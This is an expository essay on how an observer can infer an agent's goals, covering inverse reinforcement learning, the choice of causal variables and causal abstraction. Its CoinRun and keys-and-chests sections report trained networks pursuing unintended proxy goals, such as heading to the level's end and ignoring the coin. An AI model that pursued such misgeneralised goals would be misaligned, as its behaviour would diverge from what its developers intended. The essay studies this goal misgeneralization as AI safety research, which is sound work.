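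If the experimenter can make any action lead to any state, a short procedure recovers the whole reward function, up to the choice of units. The experimenter first pairs off the states and lets the agent either stay or switch to the other state in the pair. Each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state, and a similar search finds the worst. In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying and a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. If cheese is best and an empty square is worst, a mouse that is indifferent between a sunflower seed and a 30% chance of cheese values the seed at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experimenter can search for every state's indifference point at the same time. For 100 states and a precision of about one thousandth, the procedure takes roughly two dozen experiments.

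Real experimenters have less power. Amin and Singh simulated one who could only build walls in a ten-by-ten maze, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. They tried Ng and Russell's method with many combinations of a single maze and a setting. Even the best combination was off by more than 5 points, on average, for the square whose value it estimated least accurately. Choosing each new maze to rule out as many reward functions as possible identified the rewards effectively.

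These results assume an agent that always acts optimally. Cao and colleagues study one that chooses better actions more often but sometimes takes worse ones, as maximum entropy policies do. Its exact probabilities carry more information than a list of best actions, yet they still do not determine the reward. For any function *v* that assigns a number to each state, the reward

*f*(*s*, *a*) = λ log π(*a* | *s*) + *v*(*s*) − γ Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *v*(*s*′)

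produces the observed policy π, where λ measures how random the agent's choices are and the sum runs over the possible next states *s*′. The function *v* turns out to be the total value of being in each state, and the observed policy puts no limit on it. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 40 unknown rewards. The policy supplies only 30 independent probabilities, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to one, so 10 numbers remain free.

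Watching an agent in one environment under one discount factor does not reveal how much of an action's appeal lies in the action itself and how much in what follows. Cao and colleagues prove that watching the same agent under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, recovers the reward up to a constant. Suppose a mouse chooses between two doors, each leading to a room that ends the trial. It picks the left door 80% of the time when the discount factor γ is 0.9 and λ is 1. It may like the door or the room behind it. An experimenter could halve γ to 0.45 by ending half of the trials before the mouse reaches a room and letting the mouse learn about the change. The mouse will still choose left 80% of the time if it likes the door, but only 67% of the time if it likes the room.

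*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that an observer cannot fully identify the reward, however many experts they watch, when the environment contains exogenous variables, which the agent's actions do not affect. A mouse may enjoy rain, but its choices need not reveal this if they cannot change the weather. The recovered reward can still be good enough to train an optimal agent for a different environment. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats partial identifiability as the general case. It groups the reward functions that a given kind of data cannot distinguish, then examines whether the differences within a group matter for the intended use. Someone who only wants an optimal policy can ignore any difference that leaves the optimal policies the same.

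### Agents that may not be rational

These methods all assume that the agent pursues its reward optimally or with a known kind of error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly, and has to work out both the planner and the reward.

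For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, at least three explanations fit:

| Planner | Reward for cheese | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| picks the best action | +1 | goes to the cheese |
| picks the worst action | −1 | goes to the cheese |
| goes to the cheese whatever the reward is | 0 | goes to the cheese |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return the same policy. Watching the agent in new environments may not reveal its goal either. A mouse that hates cheese but always does the opposite of what would serve its goal will behave exactly like a competent cheese-lover in every maze. MacDermott and colleagues' score has the same limitation, because it stays the same when the supposed utility is multiplied by −1.

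Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity does not justify rejecting the cheese-hating mouse, however far-fetched it sounds. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Running the planner on the reward yields the policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy. But an indifferent planner can be written with little more than a copy of the policy. So can a planner that always grabs the largest immediate reward, together with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else. These empty explanations are therefore among the simplest. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds only two minus signs, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original.

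The argument depends on the programming language, because a language could be designed so that the intended explanation has a one-character name and all others are enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to languages that can express basic operations, such as reversing a sign, in a short program.

They also argue, without a proof, that the intended explanation of human behaviour is more complicated than the empty ones, because it would have to include the strength of each human bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about what counts as rational, so an observer has to make choices that the behaviour does not settle.

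This part of the argument is weaker for a mouse. "It competently seeks cheese" may be the shortest description of what the mouse does across thousands of mazes. If so, the empty explanations would have no advantage. But the reversed explanation would be only slightly longer, which gives us little reason to believe that the mouse loves cheese rather than hates it.

People nevertheless judge one another's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions do not come from observation alone. Kenton and colleagues make such an assumption explicit when they require agents to choose optimally. The conclusion that behaviour alone does not determine an agent's goals is close to what philosophers call the indeterminacy of interpretation. It does not support the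 idea that goals are relative to variables, because the ambiguity is there in every variable set. Adding hunger or smell to the model adds new candidate rewards, and each of them also has a reversed version.

Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety* that, without further assumptions, behaviour alone cannot reveal both an agent's goal and its model of the world. Levine describes a delivery drone that puts a pizza down in traffic because its map labels a highway as its destination. A drone with an accurate map and the goal of obstructing the road could do the same.

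### A warm room or a cheap bill

Compagno (2023), in *Final models*, gives an example in which rival goals concern different variables. The weather is bad or good, the heating is off or on, the room is cold, warm or hot, and the electricity bill is cheap or expensive. Good weather and heating each make the room one step warmer, and only the heating affects the bill. Compagno supposes that someone controls the heating for a purpose, and works out which situations each purpose allows:

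| Weather | Heating | Room | Bill | Wants it warm | Wants it never hot | Wants it never cold | Wants a cheap bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bad | off | cold | cheap | no | yes | no | yes |
| good | off | warm | cheap | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| bad | on | warm | expensive | yes | yes | yes | no |
| good | on | hot | expensive | no | no | yes | no |

A person who wants a warm room turns the heating on in bad weather and off in good weather, while a person who cares only about a low bill leaves it off in both. Compagno points out that an observer can tell these goals apart without running an experiment, by checking whether the heating depends on the weather.

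This works only if the records include bad weather. In good weather with the heating off, the room is warm and the bill is low, so all four goals fit. Suppose two observers study the same household during a run of good weather. One records the heating and the temperature, and says that the household wants a warm room. The other records the heating and the bill, and says that it wants to save money. If they pool their variables, they can state both hypotheses and see that the records do not favour either. Their disagreement is then ordinary underdetermination rather than a result of their different variables, and records from a cold day can resolve it.

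On that day the heating comes on. The observer who has been recording bills sees an expensive one and must give up the hypothesis that the goal is to save money. Replacing it with the right hypothesis requires a variable for temperature, which only the observer who has been recording temperatures has.

Even with all four variables and both kinds of weather, some goals remain hard to separate. A person who keeps the room warm in all weather also keeps it from ever being hot or cold. Compagno's table would distinguish a person who only wants to avoid heat, because that person sometimes tolerates a cold room. But if that person happened to use the heating whenever the weather was bad, the records would not show the difference. And if the person never used the heating, the same records would also fit the goal of a low bill.

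Compagno sorts such problems into two types. In the first, one outcome lies further along the same causal chain as the other, as when someone goes to the cinema and runs into an old friend, and may have gone for the film or for the friend. In the second, the outcomes lie on separate branches, as when someone opens a window, which lets in fresh air and also cools the room. To tell which outcome was the goal, the observer needs records of other occasions when one occurred without the other, such as many cinema visits or windows opened in different seasons. The observer must also decide beforehand which variable represents the action. Compagno says the method can identify an action's purpose but cannot show that something is an action.

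### CoinRun

A well-known demonstration of rival goals in machine learning uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. Langosco and colleagues, who first reported the experiment in 2021, trained a neural network on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The goals "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" therefore led to the same reward in every training level.

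The researchers then put the coin in random places. The network still steered past enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. It missed the coin somewhat less often than a player who couldn't see it would have, but this doesn't necessarily mean that it was seeking the coin. *CoinRun* (2023), which reports a 3.63% advantage for a similar agent, suggests that the agent may just have learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

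When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the network went for the coin far more often in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which the coin could be anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training, and the agent then coped with coins anywhere in the level. In both cases, the training rewards now fit one hypothesis better than the other.

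The *CoinRun* paper describes another approach, in which an agent trained with the coin always on the right and then kept learning in levels where the coin had moved, without any information about rewards there. The agent learned to go for the coin. The rewards it had received fitted going right and going for the coin equally well, so its preference for the coin must have come from how the algorithm generalised from them.

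"Reach the right-hand end" is also ambiguous, because the levels ended in a wall, and the network's goal could have been to reach the wall or simply to move right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the network reached the wall, it passed through and kept going. Yet its critic gave the highest estimates of future reward just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no significant difference to them. The actor and the critic had trained together on the same rewards, but they favoured different things, and neither favoured the coin.

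In another of their games, the network had to collect keys to open chests, and only the chests gave a reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers tested it with twice as many keys as chests, the network went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. In 2026, Arghal and colleagues also saw a language model pick up keys it did not need.

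These were small networks trained on a single game, so the experiments show how such goals can arise but not how often they arise in current systems. No one can yet predict these goals reliably. Levine wrote in September 2026 that a theory that could predict an agent's goals from its training would be an important advance in AI safety.

### Separating two features by intervention

In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) show how to find out which of two correlated features an agent follows. They use a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at the end of one arm and a floor of either grass or sand. They trained agent A only in mazes where sand went with a pill on the left and grass with a pill on the right. They trained agent B on all four combinations of floor and pill position.

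The researchers then tested both agents in mazes like those A had trained in. The agents behaved almost identically, and went to the pill at least 98.7% of the time. Next, the researchers moved the pill independently of the floor, and separately changed the floor. The table gives the probability that each agent turned left or right, estimated from 1,000 runs.

| Condition | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
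| pill seen on the left, agent goes left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| pill seen on the right, agent goes right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| experimenter puts pill on the left, agent goes left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| experimenter puts pill on the right, agent goes right | 0.473 | 0.996 |

Agent A was following the floor and agent B the pill. When the experimenter chose the pill's position, A found it about half the time, as it would by chance. When the experimenter chose the floor, A's turn was almost completely predictable, while B went each way about equally often.

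Observation had concealed this because, in the original mazes, a pill on the left always came with sand. The probability that an agent goes left when the pill is on the left is an average over the two kinds of floor, so only A's behaviour on sand counted. When the experimenter sets the pill's position, it no longer carries any information about the floor, and each floor counts in proportion to how common it is. An agent that always goes left on sand and right on grass then goes left with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, wherever the pill is.

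Moving the pill showed that A was not following it, but did not show what A was following instead. Déletang and colleagues tested the floor because they already suspected it, and they acknowledge that finding the responsible feature can be much harder than discovering a problem.

### Variables that nobody thought to vary

An experiment can distinguish two goals only if it changes something that affects them differently. This also limits Amin and Singh's procedure for recovering a reward function, because the experimenter has to list the states in advance. Suppose the list contains only the left and right squares, and the cheese stays on the right. The procedure will correctly find that the mouse prefers the right square, but no further experiment on those two states will show that the cheese is the reason.

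If someone then moves the cheese to the left, the mouse will go left. The earlier trials required the right-hand square to be worth at least as much as the left, and the new ones require the opposite. Only equal rewards for the two squares fit both sets of trials, so the observer has to conclude that the mouse does not care where it is. This is true, but the mouse still has a goal, since it got the cheese every time. When an agent behaves consistently in each environment but only a constant reward fits them all, a missing variable is a likely explanation.

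No such warning appears if nobody moves the cheese, and moving it does not rule out every rival goal. Langosco and colleagues trained another network to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The line was in a different place each time, so the network could not succeed by learning a location, and an observer might reasonably have concluded that its goal was to reach the line. The researchers then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time, excluding runs in which it had to cross the line to get there.

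## Whether some sets of variables are better than others

Most of the variable sets compared so far differ in what they leave out, but two sets can also contain the same information and still lead to different scores. If nothing favours one over the other, Abel and colleagues have a good case for calling the choice of a frame arbitrary. But if some sets are better for reasons that don't depend on anyone's interests, goals could be relative to variables without being up to the observer.

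### A recoding that loses no information

On a grid without ice, the mouse that can see the cheese goes to it 80% of the time, and the cheese is on the left as often as on the right. One observer records each movement as "left" or "right". Another records it as "towards the cheese" or "away from it", as MacDermott and colleagues do when they first describe their example. If both also record where the cheese is, each can work out the other's records, because a mouse that went towards cheese on the left must have gone left.

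Suppose each observer uses MEG, which measures how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random choice does, with the mouse's action as the only target. In the left/right coding the score is 0, as it was when the target was the mouse's final position. In the other coding, a utility function can assign higher utility to "towards", which describes 80% of the movements, and the score is 0.19.

| Mouse | Action coded as left or right | Action coded as towards or away |
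|---|---|---|
| approaches the cheese 80% of the time | 0 | 0.19 |
| always approaches the cheese | 0 | 0.69 |
| always goes right | 0.69 | 0 |

The recoding exchanges the scores of the last two mice, although neither has changed its behaviour.

The disagreement disappears if the target also includes the cheese's position, because any utility function of direction and cheese position can be rewritten as a function of towards/away and cheese position. The observers also agree on the score for getting the cheese, since both use the same variable for that. They disagree only when the target is the action alone, because one describes the action as a direction and the other as towards or away from the cheese.

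### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman (not the Goodman who reviewed the maze experiments) raised a similar problem in the 1950s. He called a thing "grue" if it is examined before some future date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. If the pattern continues, emeralds first examined after that date will be green according to one description and blue according to the other.

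The objection that "grue" is suspicious because its definition mentions a date depends on which words we start with. Someone who grows up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which applies to things that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise, would define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise".

The two codings of the mouse's action are related in the same way. "Towards" means left when the cheese is on the left and right when it is on the right, and "left" means towards when the cheese is on the left and away when it is on the right. If the cheese has always been on the right and the mouse has always gone there, an observer who codes its action as left or right will expect it to keep going right. An observer who codes it as towards or away will expect it to keep going towards the cheese, so the two will make opposite predictions when the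 cheese is on the left.

Here an experimenter can move the cheese and see what happens, whereas nobody can examine a future emerald today. But an experiment never removes the problem completely. However many trials the observers run, "towards the cheese until next January, and away after that" fits the records as well as "towards the cheese" does, so they need some reason besides the records to reject it.

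*Green and grue causal variables* applies this problem to causal modelling. It examines how far the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simpler causal systems, can help in choosing between equivalent sets of variables.

### What an experimenter can set

In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) hold that the choice of variables is partly subjective, but that once someone has made it, the world determines which equations correctly describe the effects of interventions. They also think that people can give reasons for and against a choice of variables, but that these reasons usually leave more than one option. The online essay *Your causal variables are irreducibly subjective* is more pessimistic. It argues that causal methods can neither supply the variables nor validate them.

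Kenton and colleagues first advise modellers to choose variables for the aspects of the environment that concern them, which depends on the modellers' interests. Their requirement that a modeller know how to measure and set each variable looks more objective. It seems to favour the left/right coding, because an experimenter can carry the mouse to the right without knowing where the cheese is, but must find the cheese before carrying the mouse towards it.

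Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, shows that this kind of advantage depends on which variables we start with. Suppose two particles that don't affect each other have positions *P*₁ and *P*₂. The mixtures *C* = 2*P*₁ + *P*₂ and *D* = *P*₁ + 2*P*₂ contain the same information. If the positions are 2 and 3, then *C* is 7 and *D* is 8. Moving the first particle to 0 changes *C* to 3 and *D* to 6, so an action on one position is an action on both mixtures. But changing *C* alone, from 7 to 4, requires moving both particles, the first to 0 and the second to 4.

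For particles that are far apart, physics gives a reason to prefer the positions to the mixtures. To change *C* alone, someone would have to adjust each particle based on where the other was at that moment, and no signal travels fast enough. The mixtures also mislead anyone who infers causes from correlations. In Spirtes's example, the positions are statistically independent, but *C* and *D* have a correlation of 0.8 even though neither affects the other and they have no common cause.

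Spirtes doubts that the argument from physics extends to most of the systems that scientists study. Inflation and national income don't occupy separate places, and a drug may well act on a mixture directly. The same doubt applies to the mouse, because which coding is easier to set depends on the equipment. An experimenter who tied the mouse to the cheese with a string and reeled it in could make it go towards the cheese without checking where the cheese was, but would have to check before making it go right.

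A more serious problem arises when a model includes a mixture but not its ingredients. Spirtes's example is a variable that records only whether two others have the same value. "Towards or away" is such a variable, because it records whether the mouse's direction matches the cheese's position. If the model includes neither the direction nor the position, changing "towards" to "away" could mean turning the mouse around or moving the cheese after the mouse has set off. The mouse misses the cheese in both cases, but ends up in a different square in each. The variable is therefore usable if the model's only outcome is whether the mouse gets the cheese, but ambiguous if the model includes the mouse's final position.

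Medical researchers had the same problem with total cholesterol, which adds together a kind that causes heart attacks and a kind that prevents them. Raising the total could cause or prevent heart attacks, depending on which kind rises. *Well-defined interventions and causal variable choice* discusses a rule that the philosopher James Woodward and others have adopted in response. Roughly, the rule is that a variable is suitable as a cause only if interventions on it are well defined. Whether a variable meets this rule depends on the other variables in the model, which fits the case of the mouse.

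### Overlapping variables and idle detail

Kenton and colleagues also require that a variable's values cover every case and that no value of one variable logically exclude a value of another. Halpern and Hitchcock explain the second requirement using a model with one variable for whether Martha says "hello" and another for whether she says "hello" loudly. An experimenter could not make her say it loudly without making her say it.

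The mouse's action can be coded as a direction or as towards/away from the cheese, and both codings pass these tests when combined with the cheese's position. (If the mouse sometimes stayed put, each coding would need a third value.) But a single model cannot contain both codings and the cheese's position, since any two of these variables fix the third. The two observers therefore have to choose between the codings, whereas observers who disagree because one of them left something out can pool their variables.

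The right number of values for a variable also depends on the rest of the model. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a stuck door that opens only if the homeowner gives it a solid push. To predict whether the door opens, the model needs only two values, one for a solid push and one for anything less. If the house also has an alarm that reacts to any push, the model needs a third value to distinguish a normal push from no push.

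Philosophers use the term proportionality for the principle that a cause should include just enough detail to account for its effect. Recording which paw the perfect mouse moves first raises its MEG score, but if nothing else in the model depends on the paw, that detail isn't needed to account for any effect, so proportionality gives a reason to leave it out. *Variable Values*, which concerns causes of disease, discusses proportionality as one of two proposed objective guides to choosing among causes.

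However, proportionality does not decide between left/right and towards/away. "Towards" contains exactly the information needed if the effect is getting the cheese, and "right" does if the effect is the mouse's final position. An observer would need to know which effect matters before applying the principle, but that is what the observer is trying to find out by looking for the mouse's goal.

### Natural properties

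The philosopher David Lewis argued that some properties are more natural than others, whatever words people use. Things that share a natural property really resemble one another, and the most natural properties are those that fundamental physics describes. The more simply another property can be defined from these, the more natural it is. Green things resemble one another in a way that grue things do not, so "green" is the better word for making predictions.

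This would exclude "towards the cheese until next January, and away after that". It is less helpful for choosing between the two ordinary codings, since both are far from fundamental physics and it is hard to see why one should be closer. "Towards" describes a decrease in the distance between two objects, which is a physical relation, while "left" depends on which way someone has turned the grid. But "towards the cheese" also depends on what counts as cheese, and physics has no such category.

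Many scientists could not use the criterion anyway. According to *A model-based approach to the problem of variable choice*, Woodward treats variable choice as a scientific problem that goes beyond deciding which properties are natural. The article argues for justifying variables by the limits of the available measurements, data and modelling techniques. These limits are facts about the investigators, and better cameras, for example, would change them without changing a mouse's goals.

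### Simpler predictions

Another approach is to prefer variables that allow shorter descriptions. A list of 100 left/right movements by the 80% mouse looks like a series of coin flips, so it takes about 100 bits to store. Recorded as towards/away, the same movements take about 72 bits, because one value is much more common than the other. The 28 bits saved are the MEG score of 0.19 per trial, summed over the 100 trials and converted from natural logarithms to bits. For the mouse that always goes right, the left/right list takes almost no space and the towards/away list takes 100 bits.

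An observer who uses left/right can make the same saving by letting the prediction depend on where the cheese is, but the rule is then more complicated, with one case for each position. We can make the comparison more precise by counting arrows in a causal model that contains the cheese's position, the mouse's action and one outcome.

| Mouse and outcome | Arrows with left/right | Arrows with towards/away |
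|---|---|---|
| seeks cheese; outcome is getting the cheese | 3 | 1 |
| seeks cheese; outcome is final position | 2 | 2 |
| always goes right; outcome is getting the cheese | 2 | 2 |
| always goes right; outcome is final position | 1 | 3 |

In the first row, the left/right model needs an arrow from the cheese's position to the action, because the mouse looks before it moves, and arrows from both the position and the action to getting the cheese. The towards/away model needs only the arrow from the action to getting the cheese, because the mouse is equally likely to approach the cheese on either side, and whether it gets the cheese depends only on whether it approaches.

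The smallest models describe both the action and the outcome in terms of what the mouse appears to pursue. This is the best evidence so far that the choice of variables need not be arbitrary, because the mouse's behaviour determines which model is smaller. But the result depends on including only one outcome. If the model includes both the final position and whether the mouse gets the cheese, simplicity never favours towards/away. The left/right and towards/away codings each need four arrows for the cheese-seeking mouse. For the mouse that always goes right, left/right needs three and towards/away needs five.

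### When a coarse model matches a fine one

Work on causal abstraction asks when a coarse model correctly summarises a more detailed one. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, start from a definition that Rubenstein and colleagues proposed in 2017, called an exact transformation. It uses a map τ that turns each state of the detailed model into a state of the coarse one, and a map ω that does the same for interventions. The coarse model passes if, for every allowed intervention *i*,

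P<sub>coarse</sub> after ω(*i*) = τ(P<sub>fine</sub> after *i*).

Intervening in the detailed model and then summarising the result must give the same probabilities as summarising the intervention and then carrying it out in the coarse model.

Suppose an experimenter places the cheese on one side and then carries the mouse to one side. The coarse model replaces both settings with a single variable whose value is "towards" or "away".

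| Cheese | Mouse | Coarse action | Gets the cheese | Final position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | towards | yes | left |
| right | right | towards | yes | right |
| left | right | away | no | right |
| right | left | away | no | left |

A coarse model passes if its outcome is whether the mouse gets the cheese, because "towards" always leads to cheese and "away" never does, and both models give an 80% chance of cheese if the experimenter leaves the mouse alone. A coarse model fails if its outcome is the mouse's final position, because "towards" leads to the left in one row and to the right in another.

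Passing also depends on which interventions are allowed. If the experimenter carries the mouse to the right without choosing where the cheese goes, the mouse goes towards the cheese in half of the trials. No intervention in the coarse model matches this, because leaving the mouse alone gives 80% and setting the coarse action gives 100% or 0%.

Beckers and Halpern give a similar example with 99 voters and two advertisements. Their coarse model records only each group's vote total and the winner. It passes if the campaign can only run or drop the advertisements. If someone could also change a single voter's vote, that change would have no clear counterpart in the coarse model.

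One objection to exact transformation is that it is too permissive, because a convenient choice of probabilities or of ω can hide real differences between two models. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives an example where a coarse model meets the definition even though it lacks a causal link that another qualifying model has. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) also prefers a stricter definition, in which τ determines which interventions correspond.

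Constructive abstraction, the strictest version in Beckers and Halpern's series, requires sorting the detailed variables into separate groups and calculating each coarse variable from its own group. The coarse model that passed above meets this condition, since towards/away comes from one group (direction and cheese position) and getting the cheese comes from another. The original recoding fails because it keeps the cheese's position as a variable and also uses that position to calculate towards/away, so the position would have to be in two groups. Two descriptions can therefore contain the same information without either being a constructive abstraction of the other.

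Researchers are still working out how these definitions relate. Beckers and Halpern also define strong abstraction, which allows every possible setting of the coarse variables as an intervention (*Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, 2026). They conjectured that, under minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is also constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) presents examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive.

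### Whether a matching model gives the same goal

A coarse model can pass the test for an exact transformation and still lead to a different goal. On the icy grid, the causal chain runs from choice to position to cheese. Dropping cheese leaves a model that matches the larger one exactly on choice and position, whichever values the experimenter sets. In both models, the mouse arrives where it aimed with probability 0.75. But Kenton and colleagues' algorithms label cheese as the utility in the larger model and position as the utility in the smaller one.

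The reason is that the test, as applied here, covers only changes to values within a trial, whereas the algorithms also rely on changes to mechanisms. If the experimenter also moves the cheese and lets the mouse learn about it, the mouse starts aiming left. Nothing in the smaller model has changed, so the two models no longer match.

Translating "the cheese has moved" as "an experimenter has set the policy to left" does not save the smaller model, because the mouse aims right if the experimenter also reverses the ice. The translation would then have to change the policy from left back to right. Rubenstein and colleagues' definition forbids this, since it requires that adding to an intervention in the detailed model never undo part of the corresponding intervention in the coarse one.

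So the smaller model fails once the test includes moving the cheese. By the same reasoning, if a mouse is driven by hunger, a model that includes the cheese but not hunger fails once the test includes swapping the cheese for filler. The choice of variables therefore depends on the choice of interventions, which again depends on our interests, since Beckers and Halpern describe the allowed interventions as those "that we care about for some reason or other".

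### Which sets remain

We can reject some sets of variables regardless of anyone's interests. A model should not contain direction, cheese position and towards/away together, because they are logically related. If it includes hunger, it should not merge real cheese and filler into "fed", because the two affect hunger differently. Excluding grue-like variables also requires a preference for natural or simple descriptions, but nearly everyone who makes predictions has that preference.

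These exclusions still leave three sets of variables for the icy grid: choice and position; choice, position and cheese; and choice, position, cheese and hunger. It is clear how to measure and intervene on the variables in each set, but for a mouse driven by hunger, each set gives a different utility.

Halpern and Hitchcock suggest a way to choose between a set of variables and a larger set that includes it. If the answer to a causal question stops changing as a modeller adds variables, there is strong reason to accept that answer. In their example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If the only variables are the two throws and whether the bottle breaks, both throws count as causes. Once the modeller adds variables for whose rock hits, only Suzy's throw does. Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that new variables change such answers only when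 they add a new causal route, as these do.

Goals are less stable. Adding a hunger variable downstream of cheese creates no new causal path from the mouse's choice to the cheese, but if the mouse is driven by hunger, it moves the utility label away from cheese. Where the label stops depends on the mouse, though an observer can never rule out that another variable would move it again.

A related choice arises for causal claims in general. Woodward first defined causes relative to a set of variables. He later dropped this relativity for the most general kind of cause, so that something counts as a cause if it is one relative to at least one set. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) defends the original version, on the ground that the theory's purpose is practical. Woodward's later approach would work badly for goals. If a mouse wanted for its own sake anything labelled a utility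 in at least one acceptable set of variables, a hungry mouse would want its position, the cheese and an end to hunger, all for their own sake.

A stricter rule would allow every physically possible intervention and accept only models that still match. The choice of model would then no longer depend on the experimenter's interests, and the rule would correctly reject the models that leave out hunger. But it also allows interventions inside the agent. In the actor-critic program, freezing the critic is physically possible, so the rule rejects the coarse model, in which one agent seeks reward, and keeps the detailed model, which has two agents and neither seeks reward. An experimenter could also freeze parts of a mouse's brain, and perhaps none of those parts seeks cheese. To say that the mouse seeks cheese, an observer has to exclude those interventions and treat the mouse as a single agent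 from the start.

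## Whether a system's internals or history settle its goal

Facts about a system may determine which variables should describe it, so observers may not need to choose them. A mouse's brain registers some differences in its surroundings and ignores others. The mouse's ancestors survived because of particular things they did, and its body needs particular things to stay alive. These facts do not depend on an observer's interests, and philosophers and AI researchers have used each kind to argue that one description of a system's goal is the right one.

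### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

An agent that does well in many situations presumably has a model of how its environment works, and the variables in that model would be good candidates for stating its goals. Two theorems give conditions under which an observer can reconstruct a model of the environment from an agent's choices.

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes one decision and pursues a utility function the observer already knows. The agent's utility depends on its decision and on circumstances the decision does not affect, as when someone bets on a race. They assume that different circumstances sometimes call for different decisions. The experimenter then makes local changes to the environment. A local change replaces a variable's value with a function of that value alone, for instance by putting the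 cheese on the left or by swapping left and right. The experimenter can also hide things from the agent or choose at random among several changes. The agent knows which change is in force and has to respond well without practice.

Suppose an idealised mouse bets on which of two boxes holds the cheese. A hidden lamp affects where the cheese goes, but the observer does not know how. The experimenter tells the mouse that with probability α someone will turn the lamp on and let the usual process place the cheese, and that otherwise someone will put the cheese in the left box. Let *r* be the probability that the cheese ends up on the right when the lamp is on. The right-hand box is the better bet when α*r* is above one half. If the mouse switches from left to right at α = 0.625, then *r* must be 0.8. If the experimenter repeats this with the lamp off and the mouse switches at about 0.83, the probability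 of the cheese ending up on the right is 0.6. The observer has therefore learned from the mouse's bets alone that the lamp influences where the cheese goes.

Richens and Everitt prove that the method works in almost all environments that meet the conditions. In these environments, an optimal agent's choices determine the complete causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that affect its utility. If the agent's expected utility falls short of the best possible by at most δ, the recovered model is approximate. For small δ, its errors grow in proportion to δ, and it may miss weak causal links. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as those where a variable changes the spread of the payoffs but not their average, so no bet would depend on it.

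Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. The environment has finitely many states, constant probabilities of moving between them, and at least two actions, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent can see which state it is in. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* steps, such as "reach the right-hand square, then return to the middle", or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent must succeed with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability. An observer can then estimate the probability *P* of any transition with an error of at most

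√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof again uses bets. Suppose the mouse on the icy grid can return to the middle after each move. The observer offers it two goals, both of which require 100 attempts to go right. The mouse achieves the first if at most *r* attempts succeed, and the second if more than *r* do. Its first action commits it to one of them. An optimal mouse chooses the second goal when *r* is low and the first when *r* is high. If it switches at about *r* = 75, it moves in the direction it chose about 75% of the time.

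For a transition with probability 0.75, the error bound is 0.065 if the agent achieves 90% of the best possible success rate on goals of up to 101 steps. If it achieves only 10%, the bound rises to 0.19, but with goals of up to 1,001 steps it falls to 0.06. Even an agent that usually fails must therefore have an accurate model encoded in its policy if it can pursue long enough goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that an observer can recover nothing about the transition probabilities from an agent that is competent only at goals for the next step. A mouse trying to reach the right-hand square in one move needs to know that aiming right is the better choice, but not how slippery the ice is.

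They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions. The average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents became able to achieve longer goals.

Neither theorem recovers a goal. In the first, the observer already knows the utility function, and in the second, the observer tells the agent what to achieve. Richens and colleagues describe their result as the counterpart of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal from behaviour and a known environment. They add that they recover how the environment really works, which may differ from the agent's own picture of it, and that they have not shown that the agent uses the recovered model to plan. To recover the agent's picture, they would have to assume that the agent has one and that its choices are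 largely consistent with it.

### In whose variables

Levine asks whose variables the recovered model is written in. In the second theorem, the model is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to every other, which does not favour any set of variables. An observer who describes the mouse as "left, with the cheese on the right" and one who describes it as "away from the cheese, with the cheese on the right" will recover the same table with different labels. Richens and colleagues make the related point that when states consist of two quantities, the table almost never determines which of the two influences the other within a single time step.

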